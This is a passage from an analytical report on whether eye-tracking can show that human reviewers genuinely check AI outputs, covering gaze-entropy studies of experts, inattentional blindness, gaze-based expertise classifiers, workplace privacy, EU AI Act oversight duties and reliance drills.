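In the thesis, the assistant's instructions and the evidence against them appeared in separate windows. Code is harder to study because the reviewer has to examine the output itself. A faulty line looks much like a correct one, and the evidence the reviewer needs may be in the written requirements, another file or the program's behavior when it runs.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), a study from Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg, examined whether labeling code as LLM-generated changes how software engineers review it. It used a Wizard-of-Oz design, in which people simulate a system that participants believe to be automated. The study reports that engineers spent longer fixating on code labeled as LLM-generated but did not review it more thoroughly.

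A company that measured only fixation time would therefore have concluded that its engineers checked LLM-generated code more carefully. The engineers might have agreed. In interviews, participants said they changed their strategy for code labelled as LLM-generated, for instance by concentrating on whether its logic was correct, but the study found a gap between how people intended to review code and how they actually did it.

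Some also used the prompt, the written request given to the LLM, to guide their review. This suggests that recording whether reviewers look from a requirement in the prompt to the code that should enforce it would be more useful than measuring time on the code. For example, if the prompt asks for a function that rejects negative numbers, researchers could leave out the line that does this in some versions and record whether people who approved the code had read the requirement. They would still need to ask what those people thought the code did, because someone can read both the requirement and the code without noticing that the code doesn't meet it.

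Other gaze studies suggest that knowing where code came from can help people find errors. Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis (2025), in *GazeCopilot*, summarise a study by Tang and colleagues in which developers were more likely to overlook flaws in a program's logic when they did not know that an LLM was involved. Elfares and colleagues call this automation bias, but people can't defer to an AI they don't know was involved. More likely, knowing about the LLM made the other developers more suspicious.

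That result and the Swedish one are compatible. A label could make reviewers suspicious enough to catch certain flaws without making them more thorough overall, and the two studies may also have measured different things. An experiment could test this by giving reviewers the same faulty code with and without a label, and recording where they looked and which faults they reported.

Elfares and colleagues also cite work by Prather and colleagues on students learning to program. Students with little confidence in their own ability were more susceptible to misleading AI output and less able to catch their own mistakes. Such students may look at a wrong suggestion for a long time because they don't understand it, then accept it because they have no better idea. A more skilled programmer might check the suggestion better while looking at it for much less time, because they see the fault at once.

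## Why do gaze measures misjudge experts?

A skilled reviewer may see in one look what a beginner needs ten looks to find, so a measure based on the amount or pattern of looking can make good checking appear careless. Such a measure can also miss an expert's inattention, because she may scan everything relevant out of habit while thinking about something else. In studies of cockpits, cars, design offices and workshops, skilled people did not consistently have higher or lower gaze entropy than less skilled people.

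### How skill changes looking

Experts recognise familiar scenes quickly. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* (Martinez, Ramirez-Tamayo and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used model in which a radiologist forms a fast impression of the whole image and then searches the details. If the left lung looks wrong to her at first glance, she can go straight to it, and her gaze record will show little searching.

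Experts may also pick up information from the edge of their vision. *Visual scanning strategies in the cockpit are modulated by pilots' expertise* (Lounis, Peysakhovich and Causse, 2021) compared 16 airline pilots with 16 people from an aerospace engineering school who knew the instruments but had never flown. The pilots held their speed better on simulated landings, with a typical error of 2.7 knots compared with the novices' 5.5. Yet the pilots' most common sequences of looks largely left out the speed indicator, while the novices' included it.

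Lounis and colleagues suggest that the pilots saw the speed scale moving while they looked at the attitude indicator beside it. The pilots may also have known which pitch and thrust settings would hold the speed, and so had less need to check it. Either way, an auditor who expected competent pilots to look at the speed scale in their usual scan would have rated the better group as less attentive.

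With experience, people also learn what they can ignore and develop scan routines that they can follow without planning each look. Lounis and colleagues found that the pilots had more sequences of looks in common than the novices did.

Researchers have proposed three theories to explain these changes. According to Ericsson and Kintsch's theory of long-term working memory, experts store and retrieve information from their field faster, so their looks should be shorter. According to Haider and Frensch's information-reduction hypothesis, experts learn to ignore irrelevant material, so more of their looks should fall on what matters. In the holistic model of Kundel, Nodine and others, experts take in a wider area at a glance, so they should reach the important places sooner and with fewer stops.

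The best-known test is a meta-analysis by Gegenfurtner, Lehtinen and Säljö, which pooled eye-tracking studies from several professions. Lounis and colleagues summarize it as finding that experts generally made more fixations on relevant areas, as information reduction predicts, and shorter fixations, as faster encoding predicts. The theories are compatible, since an expert could encode faster, ignore more and see more widely at the same time.

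None of them predicts whether gaze entropy should rise or fall with expertise. An expert who ignores half the display concentrates her gaze, which lowers stationary gaze entropy (SGE). An expert who looks at each spot more briefly has time to visit more of the display, which can raise SGE. Which effect is larger will depend on how much of the display matters for the task.

Even the simpler measures vary in how they relate to expertise within a single profession. Martinez and colleagues tabulate results from van der Gijp and others' review of 22 radiology studies. More expert participants spent less time on the image in ten of the studies and made fewer fixations in four. They covered more of the image in two studies and less of it in two.

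### No single direction of entropy marks skill

Lounis and colleagues found that pilots had higher gaze transition entropy (GTE) than novices, averaging 1.56 bits compared with 1.22. They had expected the pilots to scan more regularly and therefore to have lower GTE. Each participant landed an Airbus-like simulator by hand three times, twice while also calling out the distance to the airfield at set intervals, and the researchers counted looks at ten areas of interest.

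Short records make GTE too low, and the pilots' records were also longer, with 188 visits to the areas per landing against 138. This bias would account for only about 0.1 bits of the 0.34-bit difference, even if all 90 possible transitions were in use.

The pilots' scans were less predictable than the novices', yet the pilots had more sequences in common. Their most frequent sequence of three looks, from the windscreen to the engine and systems display and back, occurred an average of 17 times per landing. The novices' most frequent one, from the windscreen to the vertical speed indicator and back, occurred six times.

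The two findings are compatible if pilots have several routines. Suppose a pilot has four practised checks that all begin at the windscreen, each moving next to a different instrument, and she uses them equally often. Every check is orderly, but GTE takes only the current area into account, so her scan has 2 bits of uncertainty at the windscreen, the same as if she were choosing among the four instruments at random.

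Among experienced participants in an engineering task, the better performers had lower SGE. Doellken, Zapata and colleagues (2021), in *Implementing innovative gaze analytic methods in design for manufacturing*, gave 16 professional engineers and 20 master's students a 13-page guideline on sheet-metal design. Each participant then designed a bracket to carry 80 kilograms, and the researchers classed participants as high performers if their designs would be cheap to make. They had predicted that high performers would show higher SGE and GTE while reading the guideline, as a sign of interest and exploration.

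Among the engineers, high performers had a normalised SGE of 0.69 and low performers 0.78. Doellken and colleagues suggest that the high performers already knew most of the content and looked only at the parts they needed. Among the students, however, high performers tended to have slightly higher SGE and GTE than low performers, perhaps because students had more to learn from reading everything.

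This contrast is suggestive at best. The loss of five recordings left nine high performers and four low performers in the comparison of engineers. Its p-value of 0.0455 was the lowest of four and would not be significant after correcting for four tests. The differences among the students could easily be due to chance, with p-values of 0.32 for SGE and 0.37 for GTE.

*Eye Gaze Entropy Reflects Individual Experience in the Context of Driving* (Arutyunova, Burashnikov and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of experience and gaze entropy, recorded 380 people in a driving simulator and another 241 on city roads in Armenia and California. Drivers who had held a licence for longer had lower stationary gaze entropy (SGE) and higher gaze transition entropy (GTE). The researchers infer that experience narrows the spread of a driver's gaze and makes its path less stereotyped.

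The relationship was weak, with experience accounting for 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in either measure when the researchers analysed the two road sites separately. Years with a licence are also a poor measure of skill, since the median driver had held one for about 20 years and the analysis did not relate gaze to how well anyone drove.

The opposite directions may partly reflect how entropy was calculated. Arutyunova and colleagues divided the view into small squares and calculated entropy over ten-second windows, long enough for perhaps 24 fixations. If each fixation lands in a different square, SGE is 4.6 bits, but estimated GTE is 0 because the record contains only one transition out of each square.

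Now suppose the driver concentrates her 24 fixations on 12 squares, two on each, and leaves each square for a different place each time. SGE falls to 3.6 bits and estimated GTE rises to nearly 1 bit. GTE rises because she returns to the same squares, so more than one exit can be recorded from each. Her choice of route need not be any less predictable. Experienced drivers may therefore have had higher GTE simply because their gaze was less spread out.

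Zaremski and Deml (2026), in *Eye and Gaze Behavior During Human Disassembly Procedures*, asked people to take apart small electric motors ten times while wearing eye-tracking glasses. They compared 23 people who rated their own handcraft experience as none or medium with 20 who rated theirs as extensive or professional. After correction for multiple tests, the groups did not differ reliably in SGE, GTE or any of the other nine gaze measures.

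The groups may not have differed much in skill either. Most participants were mechanical engineering students, and only three reported professional experience. On the first attempt, 14 of the 23 less experienced people took the motor apart completely, compared with 15 of the 20 more experienced ones. The entropy measure was also insensitive to what people looked at, because the researchers calculated it from a 4-by-4 grid fixed to the view from the glasses. When participants turned their heads, the same square covered a different part of the workbench.

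| Comparison | SGE of the more skilled or experienced group | GTE of the more skilled or experienced group |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots and non-pilots, landing | Not reported | Higher |
| High- and low-performing engineers, reading a guideline | Lower | No clear difference |
| High- and low-performing students, reading a guideline | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Longer- and shorter-licensed drivers | Lower | Higher |
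| Higher and lower self-rated handcraft skill, taking motors apart | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Experts have higher gaze entropy than novices in some studies and lower in others. Arutyunova and colleagues cite a study in which expert operators of remote-controlled machinery had lower stationary gaze entropy (SGE) and gaze transition entropy (GTE) than novices, and another in which experienced drivers had higher values of both. They also cite Kosel and others, who found higher gaze entropy in expert teachers because the experts kept looking back at every student in the class. Doellken and colleagues cite an experiment with physics problems in which novices switched more between areas and had higher GTE than experts.

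Much of this variety makes sense given the tasks. A teacher has to watch the whole class, whereas someone solving a physics problem needs only the relevant quantities. If the task determines how experts' gaze differs from novices', a hospital can't use a rule from cockpits or classrooms to judge which of its radiologists are reading scans skilfully.

### The same scan can be skilled or careless

A short, regular gaze pattern may reflect skilled checking or habitual approval. Suppose two radiologists with 15 years' experience each spend 12 seconds on a head CT. Both look at the same regions in the same order, glance at the AI tool's score and approve it. One would have stopped if she had seen a bleed, while the other has approved 40 normal scans in a row and no longer expects one. As long as the scans are normal, their gaze records can be identical.

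A long, irregular scan is just as ambiguous, because it may come from a thorough search or from confusion. In Zaremski and Deml's disassembly study, participants looked back more often at places they had already seen when they were uncertain. The study classed participants as uncertain both on the first attempt, when they didn't know how to take the motor apart, and on a later one, when a hidden gear had jammed. Looking back was a sign of inexperience in the first case and a sensible response to a real fault in the second.

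These ambiguities matter most when an organisation sets a threshold using novices, who are usually easier to recruit than experts. In the cockpit study by Lounis and colleagues, the reported test statistic implies a standard deviation of about 0.39 bits within each group. (The paper gives 0.2, which instead matches the half-width of a 95 per cent confidence interval.) Suppose an airline classifies a scan as disorganised if its GTE exceeds 1.61 bits, one standard deviation above the novices' average. If scores follow a bell curve, the rule would flag about 16 per cent of the novices and 45 per cent of the professional pilots.

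A minimum reading time could also penalise experts who work well. Doellken and colleagues describe earlier work by Reimlinger and others in which novice engineers did better when they used a design guideline more intensively and more often, while experts did better when they used it less. A company that studied only the novices would conclude that more reading leads to better designs. If it then set a minimum reading time for everyone based on the successful novices, it would flag its best experts.

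The same kind of threshold can pass experts who have become complacent. Suppose trainee radiologists tend to miss nodules because they leave parts of the lungs unexamined, so a hospital requires each reader's gaze to cover 80 per cent of the lungs. An experienced radiologist whose usual route covers 90 per cent will meet the requirement even when she is barely thinking about what she sees. Her colleague, who can recognise healthy tissue without looking directly at it, may cover 60 per cent and fail.

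Even experienced specialists may lapse in this way. When the mammography readers studied by Taib and colleagues used an AI tool, they found far fewer of the cancers it missed than they did without it, although their gaze hardly changed. Conversely, an intensive-care doctor who rejected an absurd dose without looking at the patient again may already have done the checking.

Comparing experts with other experts would remove some of the unfairness but not the ambiguity, because the two radiologists who spend 12 seconds on each scan are equally experienced. Comparing each with her own past record would reveal a sudden change, but not a habit of approval that developed slowly or predated the recordings.

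### The gorilla in the lung scan

People often fail to notice something in plain view when they are concentrating on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, viewers count the passes between basketball players in a video, and about half don't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through.

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, tested whether experts overlook unexpected things in their own field. They asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules, and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last case. Twenty of the radiologists (83 per cent) did not report seeing it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at its location.

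An auditor with only the gaze record would have counted those 12 people as having inspected that part of the scan. In a sense they had, because they were looking for small white nodules and there were none there. They failed to notice something they weren't looking for. When radiologists fixate a nodule and still miss it, the nodule may be faint, but the gorilla was much larger than anything they were searching for.

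*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of real findings that doctors missed while looking for something else. In one study, neuroradiologists read the MRI scans of 60 patients known to have lesions. In routine readings, they missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who knew which kind of lesion to look for each found at least one lesion in 55 or 56 of the 60 patients, on average.

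Hults and colleagues warn against calling every such miss inattentional blindness. The term strictly applies only when the missed object is completely unexpected, the person's task does not require finding it, and the researcher directly establishes whether the person noticed it. A radiologist reading an MRI scan knows it may contain a lesion, so she has a reason to give that possibility some attention. Once a participant has spotted one gorilla, the next is no longer unexpected, so most experiments can test each person only once.

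Later studies conflict on whether expertise makes people more or less likely to notice the unexpected. Hults and colleagues describe a simulated traffic stop in which 58 per cent of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33 per cent of experienced officers. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in one of the fingerprints that people were comparing. When the gorilla was large, professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it.

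Robson and Tangen think this probably reflects expertise, because the analysts had learned to filter out whatever didn't help them match prints. That would also explain the difference from the police study, since a gun matters a great deal in a traffic stop and the gorilla was largely irrelevant to the match. Expertise may help people notice what they were trained to treat as important, but make them more likely to miss the rest. But two experiments with such different tasks can't establish this, and Hults and colleagues describe the evidence from outside medicine as mixed and based mostly on small samples.

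In medicine too, experts could plausibly notice either more or less than novices. Hults and colleagues point out that experienced radiologists may have attention to spare because they find the search easier, and that abnormalities may stand out to them because they know what normal looks like. But novices who aren't sure where to look may spend more time on apparently normal regions, and so find something an expert would have skipped.

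The danger for people who review AI outputs is that they will miss unfamiliar kinds of error. A radiologist who has used a tool for a year may know that it tends to mistake calcium deposits for bleeding, and check every bleed it outlines for that mistake. If the tool outlines a bleed correctly but reports it on the wrong side of the brain, she may read the word "left" without noticing that it is wrong. Her gaze would still go from the report to the outline and back, as it does when she checks properly.

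A hospital probably couldn't solve this by selecting people with good attention. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 38 articles that found little evidence that standard measures of cognitive ability predict who will notice an unexpected object. They suggest adding a review by someone with different expectations or a different task, who might expect the object.

### Can software learn what expert gaze looks like?

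One possible answer to these problems is to train software on experts' gaze instead of setting simple thresholds. A model can combine many features of a scan, and nobody has to decide beforehand whether high or low entropy is good. Two recent projects show that software can distinguish experts from novices to some extent, but neither tested whether it can detect when an expert has checked something.

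*AutoSIGHT* (Dowling, Porubcin and Czajka, 2025) recorded people judging whether pictures of irises were normal. The abnormal ones included diseased eyes, glass eyes, printed copies and AI-generated images, some of which might fool an iris scanner. The usable recordings came from 6 experts (iris-recognition researchers or ophthalmologists) and 53 non-experts. The experts made more fixations, which were shorter and closer together.

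The software classified people as experts or non-experts from their gaze position, the number and average length of their fixations, and the average distance between fixations. Its average area under the curve (guessing would score 0.5) was 0.75 with five seconds of gaze data and 0.83 with 30 seconds.

Dowling and colleagues rightly tested each model on people left out of its training data. But they had so few experts that each model was trained on only four and tested on one expert and one non-expert. The results varied greatly with the choice of people. For the five-second windows, the standard deviation was 0.24, so a model one standard deviation below average was little better than guessing.

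The better result for 30 seconds is also less useful than it looks, because a window that long would usually include a good deal of gaze from after the decision. Participants took 9.5 seconds on average to give their first answer, and then explained it aloud while still looking at the picture. Looking at an iris to explain why they had called it abnormal is not the kind of checking that matters for oversight.

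Dowling and colleagues left out whether people answered correctly because nobody would know the right answer in advance in real use, which is reasonable for software that has to work immediately. As a result, the software learned to recognise whether someone belonged to the expert or non-expert group, and the groups overlapped in ability. Experts got between 39 and 52 of the 54 pictures right, and non-experts between 32 and 45, so at least one non-expert outperformed at least one expert.

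The software sometimes gave non-experts high scores, which the researchers attribute to brief periods of expert-level performance. They may be right, since many of the pictures were easy. But they don't report whether the non-experts answered correctly when they scored high, so the high scores could equally have been the software's mistakes.

They also conclude that the method should work in other fields because it uses only general features of gaze, but the radiology review gives a reason to doubt this. In four of its 22 studies, experts made fewer fixations than less experienced people, and none found that they made more. A model trained on iris images to treat many fixations as a sign of expertise might give those radiologists low scores.

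In the main experiment by Martinez and colleagues, one radiology faculty member with nine years in the post and one radiology resident with three years of training each read 55 chest X-rays. The researchers divided each image into a grid and each reading into periods, and counted the fixations in every square during every period. Several of their models distinguished the two people's readings perfectly, with an area under the curve of 1.0.

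Such a result can't show the effect of experience when it comes from only two people. The models were trained on some of each person's readings and tested on the others, so they only had to tell the two people apart. Similarly, training a program to tell one 70-year-old's handwriting from one 20-year-old's would not show how handwriting changes with age.

A second dataset included four faculty members and four residents, who each read 27 images, and the best average fell to 0.82. Even this is probably optimistic, because the models were tested on readings from people whose other readings were in the training data. A model could therefore have scored higher by recognising the reader. The researchers also reported the grid sizes and time divisions that worked best. To show that the models recognise experience, the researchers would have to test them on radiologists whose readings were not used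 in training.

Even if software could identify experts without error from the gaze of hundreds of radiologists, it would not show that an expert had checked a particular case. In the training data, every reading by a faculty member is labeled expert, including any she did while tired, distracted or simply trusting the AI. A model trained on these labels learns the gaze patterns that experts share, and an expert may show most of them even when reading carelessly. It can also be doubtful whether the person is an expert at all. The search-and-rescue "experts", for example, were labeled that way because they scored well on two attention tests.

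The mistake could have consequences because Dowling and colleagues want to use expertise scores to decide how much weight to give the human and the AI in joint decisions. If an expert accepts the AI's answer out of habit while her eyes follow their usual path, the system would give her a high score and treat her agreement as a strong independent opinion, even though she had only copied the AI's answer.

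Software meant to detect checking would need different labels. Researchers could have experts review outputs that contain known errors, label each recording by whether the expert caught the error, and test the model on mistakes made by other experts. The model would then have to distinguish an expert's successful reviews from her failed ones, rather than from a novice's reviews. It might still miss some failures. To identify the 12 radiologists who looked at the gorilla without seeing it, the software would have to distinguish their fixations from those of someone who looked at the same spot and noticed it.

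## Could gaze monitoring be used to check reviewers at work?

Gaze monitoring would be a poor way to score individual reviewers at work. A tracker can't always show which of two neighbouring fields a person looked at, and anyone who knows the scoring rule can satisfy it without checking anything. Gaze records are more useful in planned tests, where the researcher knows what the reviewer should have noticed.

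### Telling an alert from the field below it

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether doctors look at a patient's latest potassium result before they override a potassium alert. The result is in the row directly below the alert, each row is 10 millimetres high, and the screen is 70 centimetres away. A good tracker's typical error of half a degree is about 6 millimetres at that distance. A doctor reading the middle of the alert is looking only 5 millimetres above the border between the rows. If the tracker's estimate is 6 millimetres too low, the software will record a look at the potassium result even if the doctor never looked at it.

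Recording more looks may not help, because a tracker's error often stays in the same direction for minutes at a time. The hospital could make the rows 30 millimetres high, so that the tracker would place a look at the middle of a row in the correct row even if it were off by one degree (12 millimetres). But eleven rows of that height would fill a 27-inch monitor from top to bottom.

The error also tends to grow during a session, which researchers call calibration drift. Calibration at the start sets how the software converts images of the eye into gaze points, and this conversion is no longer accurate once the person slumps or her glasses slip. An experimenter can recalibrate between blocks of trials, but a radiologist would have to keep interrupting her shift to do it.

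Trackers lose data too. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can’t Always Tell*, excluded trials in which less than 80 per cent of the gaze data was valid. A 30-second trial could therefore stay in the analysis with 6 seconds missing. A look at a potassium result might take half a second and could easily fall within a gap, so the hospital couldn't conclude from the recording that the doctor never looked.

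Researchers can discard a bad recording, but a hospital still has to decide how to treat the reviewer's approval. Treating missing data as a failure to check will penalise people whose eyes are hard to track. Cho and colleagues lost more than half of their participants to poor tracking.

### Screen-mounted trackers, glasses and webcams

A screen-mounted eye tracker works only while the reviewer faces it from roughly the right distance. If she turns to a paper chart or a second monitor, the software records her gaze data as missing, even though she may be looking at the best evidence available.

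Eye-tracking glasses let people move around, as the intensive-care doctors did in the study by Nagendran and colleagues. But the glasses measure gaze relative to a head-mounted camera, so a person or a program has to work out which object the wearer was looking at. The camera also films patients and colleagues.

Webcams are the cheapest option and the least accurate. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) analysed webcam recordings of 126 people reading in English, 51 in Spanish and 19 in German as they searched a short text for the answer to a question. During calibration, the software scored how well it detected looks at known points, and the median score was 24 per cent for the English readers, 35 for the Spanish and 42 for the German.

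A webcam's accuracy shouldn't depend on the language of the text, so the groups probably differed in their equipment or surroundings. Gaze entropy was highest in the English group and lowest in the German one. When the researchers removed the worst recordings and the wrong answers, entropy fell in all three languages, and most in English. Some of that fall may reflect real differences in reading, but a poor webcam also scatters the estimated gaze. An employer who compared staff working from home could therefore mistake a bad webcam for erratic reading.

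Brandl and colleagues averaged the gaze of everyone who read a text, but could still only partly recover which words contained the answer. The area under the curve was around 0.6 for English and Spanish and 0.7 for German, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A webcam record of one person reading one report would be much weaker evidence that she had read a particular phrase.

### New users, new screens and different advice

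A gaze model learns how gaze relates to something else, such as reported confidence, in one group of people using one display. That relation may change with different people or a different display. If a designer moves the explanation panel closer to the scan, the saccades between them get shorter, and a model that uses saccade length may give a different score even though the reviewer checks just as carefully. A model fitted to trainees may misjudge experts. RelEYEance, which detected over-reliance during drone monitoring, would need new tests before a hospital could use it on radiologists.

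The AI's advice may also change the relation. Sun, Wei and colleagues asked 54 people to read claims and the evidence for them, then decide whether each claim was true. Each person did four trials without AI, four with correct advice and four with incorrect advice. People felt more confident with advice than without it, even when it was wrong, but their accuracy did not differ reliably between the conditions. They made fewer fixations on the evidence with correct advice than with either no advice or incorrect advice.

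The researchers trained seven types of model to predict from eye-tracking data whether a person would report high or low cognitive load, and tested them on people left out of the training data. They also trained separate versions for each condition. For six of the seven types, the area under the curve was 0.62 to 0.68 without AI, 0.57 to 0.63 with incorrect advice and 0.52 to 0.60 with correct advice. Gaze therefore predicted load least well when the advice was correct, and a good tool's advice is correct most of the time.

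Sun, Wei and colleagues conclude that the link between gaze and people's mental states changes with the AI condition. This is plausible, but each condition had at most 216 trials, and they don't report training a model in one condition and testing it in another, which would be the most direct test.

They recommend that gaze models account for the condition, including whether the advice is correct. A hospital could tell the software whether advice was on the screen, but it wouldn't need a gaze model if it already knew that the advice was wrong.

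The researchers improved some predictions by combining gaze with users' demographic details, their experience and knowledge of AI, and their answers to a questionnaire on how readily they trust technology. With all conditions pooled, this raised the area under the curve for cognitive load by 0.04 to 0.14 in six of the seven types of model and left the other unchanged. The largest gain was from 0.62 to 0.76. For confidence, no model gained more than 0.03.

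These gains would be awkward to use at work because software that considers age or gender could give different scores to two reviewers with identical gaze records. The sample was also narrow, since 48 of the 54 participants were women and 36 were under 25.

An organisation would care more about whether the reviewer's decision was right. Most of the models predicted this from gaze alone about as accurately as a program that always predicted "right". Their accuracy was 79 per cent, which the researchers describe as relatively reliable, but people were right in about 79 per cent of trials. The area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance, was between 0.49 and 0.62. When the advice was incorrect, which is when a warning would be most useful, it was between 0.46 and 0.61.

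### Flagging both high and low entropy

Since neither high nor low gaze entropy is always a bad sign, software could flag both extremes. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, studied 41 people who each took over from an automated car 32 times in a simulator. Their model used each driver's behaviour after the takeover to estimate how uncertain her perception was, how slowly she reacted and how sensitive she was to fast-approaching objects, then predicted whether she would crash. The researchers used gaze only to check these estimates, not to warn drivers.

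The model gave at least half a second's warning in 89.5 per cent of 200 takeovers that involved a collision. A version without the cognitive limits did so in 41.5 per cent. The test included only takeovers with collisions, so it didn't measure how often the model would warn drivers who were in no danger.

To check the estimates of perceptual uncertainty, the researchers divided the driver's view into nine areas and calculated stationary gaze entropy and gaze transition entropy. They treated very high entropy as a sign of disorganised search and very low entropy as a sign of tunnel vision. They counted a moment as abnormal if its entropy was below the 10th percentile or above the 75th for that session.

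By definition, about 10 per cent of moments lie below the lower threshold and 25 per cent above the upper one, so each measure flags about 35 per cent of the recording however well the person drives. If the two measures were independent, at least one of them would flag 58 per cent of the recording. The researchers also flagged moments when fixations were unstable. They don't explain why they flag high entropy more readily than low entropy.

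Because so much of the recording was flagged, the model's estimates could easily appear to agree with gaze. A period of high estimated uncertainty counted as a match if it overlapped at all with a period of abnormal gaze. On average, more than 75 per cent of the periods of high estimated uncertainty matched, but Sun, Wang and colleagues don't report how many would have matched by chance. About half of the periods of abnormal gaze didn't match any period of high estimated uncertainty.

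Percentile thresholds would be even less suitable for judging reviewers. If software calculated SGE for each of a radiologist's 100 cases in a day, it would flag about 35 of them whether she had checked every scan or none, and training that improved her checking would not reduce that number.

A hospital could instead take the thresholds from her earlier sessions. The number of flags could then change, but harder cases or more interruptions would also change it. To justify any threshold, the hospital would need evidence that reviewers miss more errors beyond it.

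### When people know that the software scores their gaze

A radiologist who knows she must look at each scan for eight seconds can do so while thinking about something else. If the rule requires her to look from the explanation to the scan three times, she can do that too. Once people move their eyes to satisfy the score, the relation the model learned between gaze and checking no longer holds.

Rewarding reviewers for looking longer may also reward them for being confused. In the webcam data, people were more likely to answer incorrectly on texts they read for longer, with correlations between reading time and accuracy ranging from −0.23 in English to −0.54 in German. Brandl and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task, which a minimum reading time would not reduce.

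Requiring people to look can fail even when nobody is trying to cheat. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object, despite reminders or explicit instructions about the system's limits.

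Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers have to understand that they need to act, and that looking at the threat isn't enough. Reviewers might likewise look at the scan because a monitor requires it, but still expect the AI to catch the bleed.

### Privacy and blame

An organisation could make gaze monitoring harder for reviewers to game by recording them secretly, but the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation makes this difficult. A gaze record linked to an employee is personal data, so the employer needs a legal basis for collecting it, normally has to tell staff what it collects and why, and may keep only what that purpose requires. Consent is a weak basis at work because employees may not feel free to refuse.

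Fatigue and illness can also affect gaze, so a manager could misuse gaze records collected for patient safety to guess at a reviewer's health. The regulation has stricter rules for health data.

To reduce this risk, a hospital could store only whether the doctor looked at the potassium result before the override, and delete the gaze coordinates. But if she disputed the record, nobody could check whether the tracker had been off by 6 millimetres.

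A hospital could also use the records to shift blame onto reviewers. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Suppose a radiologist has 12 seconds per scan and misses a bleed. If the record shows that her gaze crossed it, the hospital may blame her instead of asking whether 12 seconds is enough.

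### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). Providers are the organisations that develop AI systems, or have them developed, and supply them under their own name. Human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

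The AI Act also requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal implications of this explicit reference. A person can be aware of the bias and still show it, so evidence that a reviewer attended training on it wouldn't show that she checks outputs.

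The article doesn't require eye tracking or a minimum viewing time. Its most specific verification rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU published amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, on 24 July, according to a guide by the law firm CMS (2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The later date would probably apply to a tool that reads CT scans.

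The Act lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as a high-risk use, so software that scored reviewers' gaze might itself need human oversight. The Act also bans AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer would therefore need legal advice before using gaze to estimate stress.

### Other ways to check reviewers

An organisation can test reviewers directly by secretly putting mistakes into an AI's advice and recording whether the reviewers reject them. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose such exercises for AI users in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, and compare them to the fake phishing emails that companies send to their own staff.

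In their main example, doctors use an AI to draft emails to patients. In perhaps one email in a thousand, the AI adds a small medical error as a drill, and the system blocks the email if the doctor tries to send it. A doctor who sends 20 such emails a day would face about four drills in a year of 220 working days. That is too few to judge her fairly, because a doctor who catches 80 per cent of errors has a 59 per cent chance of missing at least one of four. But a department of 50 such doctors would face about 220 drills a year, enough to estimate the department's overall catch rate to within about five percentage points.

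Drills also have risks. A planted error could harm a patient if the safeguards failed, and staff might become anxious or start rejecting good advice. Some might switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues recommend explaining each drill's purpose to users afterward, and using a separate training environment when a mistake would be too dangerous. They outline a trial with about 150 medical students to test whether drills reduce over-reliance, but report no results.

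A hospital can also ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This can show whether they are examining the cases, even when the AI is right. A radiologist who never reads the scans would often be wrong if she had to mark the location of any bleed. A yes-or-no question would be a weaker check when bleeds are rare, because she could always answer "no" and usually be right. The method takes time on every case and can't reveal an error that the reviewer and the AI share.

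Interaction logs are easier to collect than gaze data, because the software already records which files a reviewer opened and when. But the logs don't show whether the reviewer read a file after opening it, and they miss any reading of evidence that was already on the screen.

| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Whether she caught that error | Why she missed it, and whether she would catch other kinds |
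| Judgement before the AI's output | What she thought without the AI, and whether she then changed her mind | Whether she checked the evidence again before changing it |
| Interaction log | Which evidence she opened, and when | Whether she looked at it |
| Gaze record | Whether her gaze reached the evidence, within the tracker's error | Whether she recognised what it meant |

### Finding out why reviewers missed an error

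Gaze monitoring is most useful when combined with these checks. Suppose 20 radiologists volunteer for a test in which the tool reports no bleeding on a scan that contains a small bleed, and 12 of them miss it. Their gaze records would show how many of the 12 never looked near the bleed. Judgements recorded before they saw the tool's result would help explain the other misses, because anyone who first reported the bleed and then withdrew the report must have seen it and deferred to the tool.

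Such a test needs only a short recording from each volunteer. The researcher can recalibrate the tracker between cases, report only group results and delete the recordings afterwards. Volunteers also have less reason to look at things just for show if their employer never sees individual scores.

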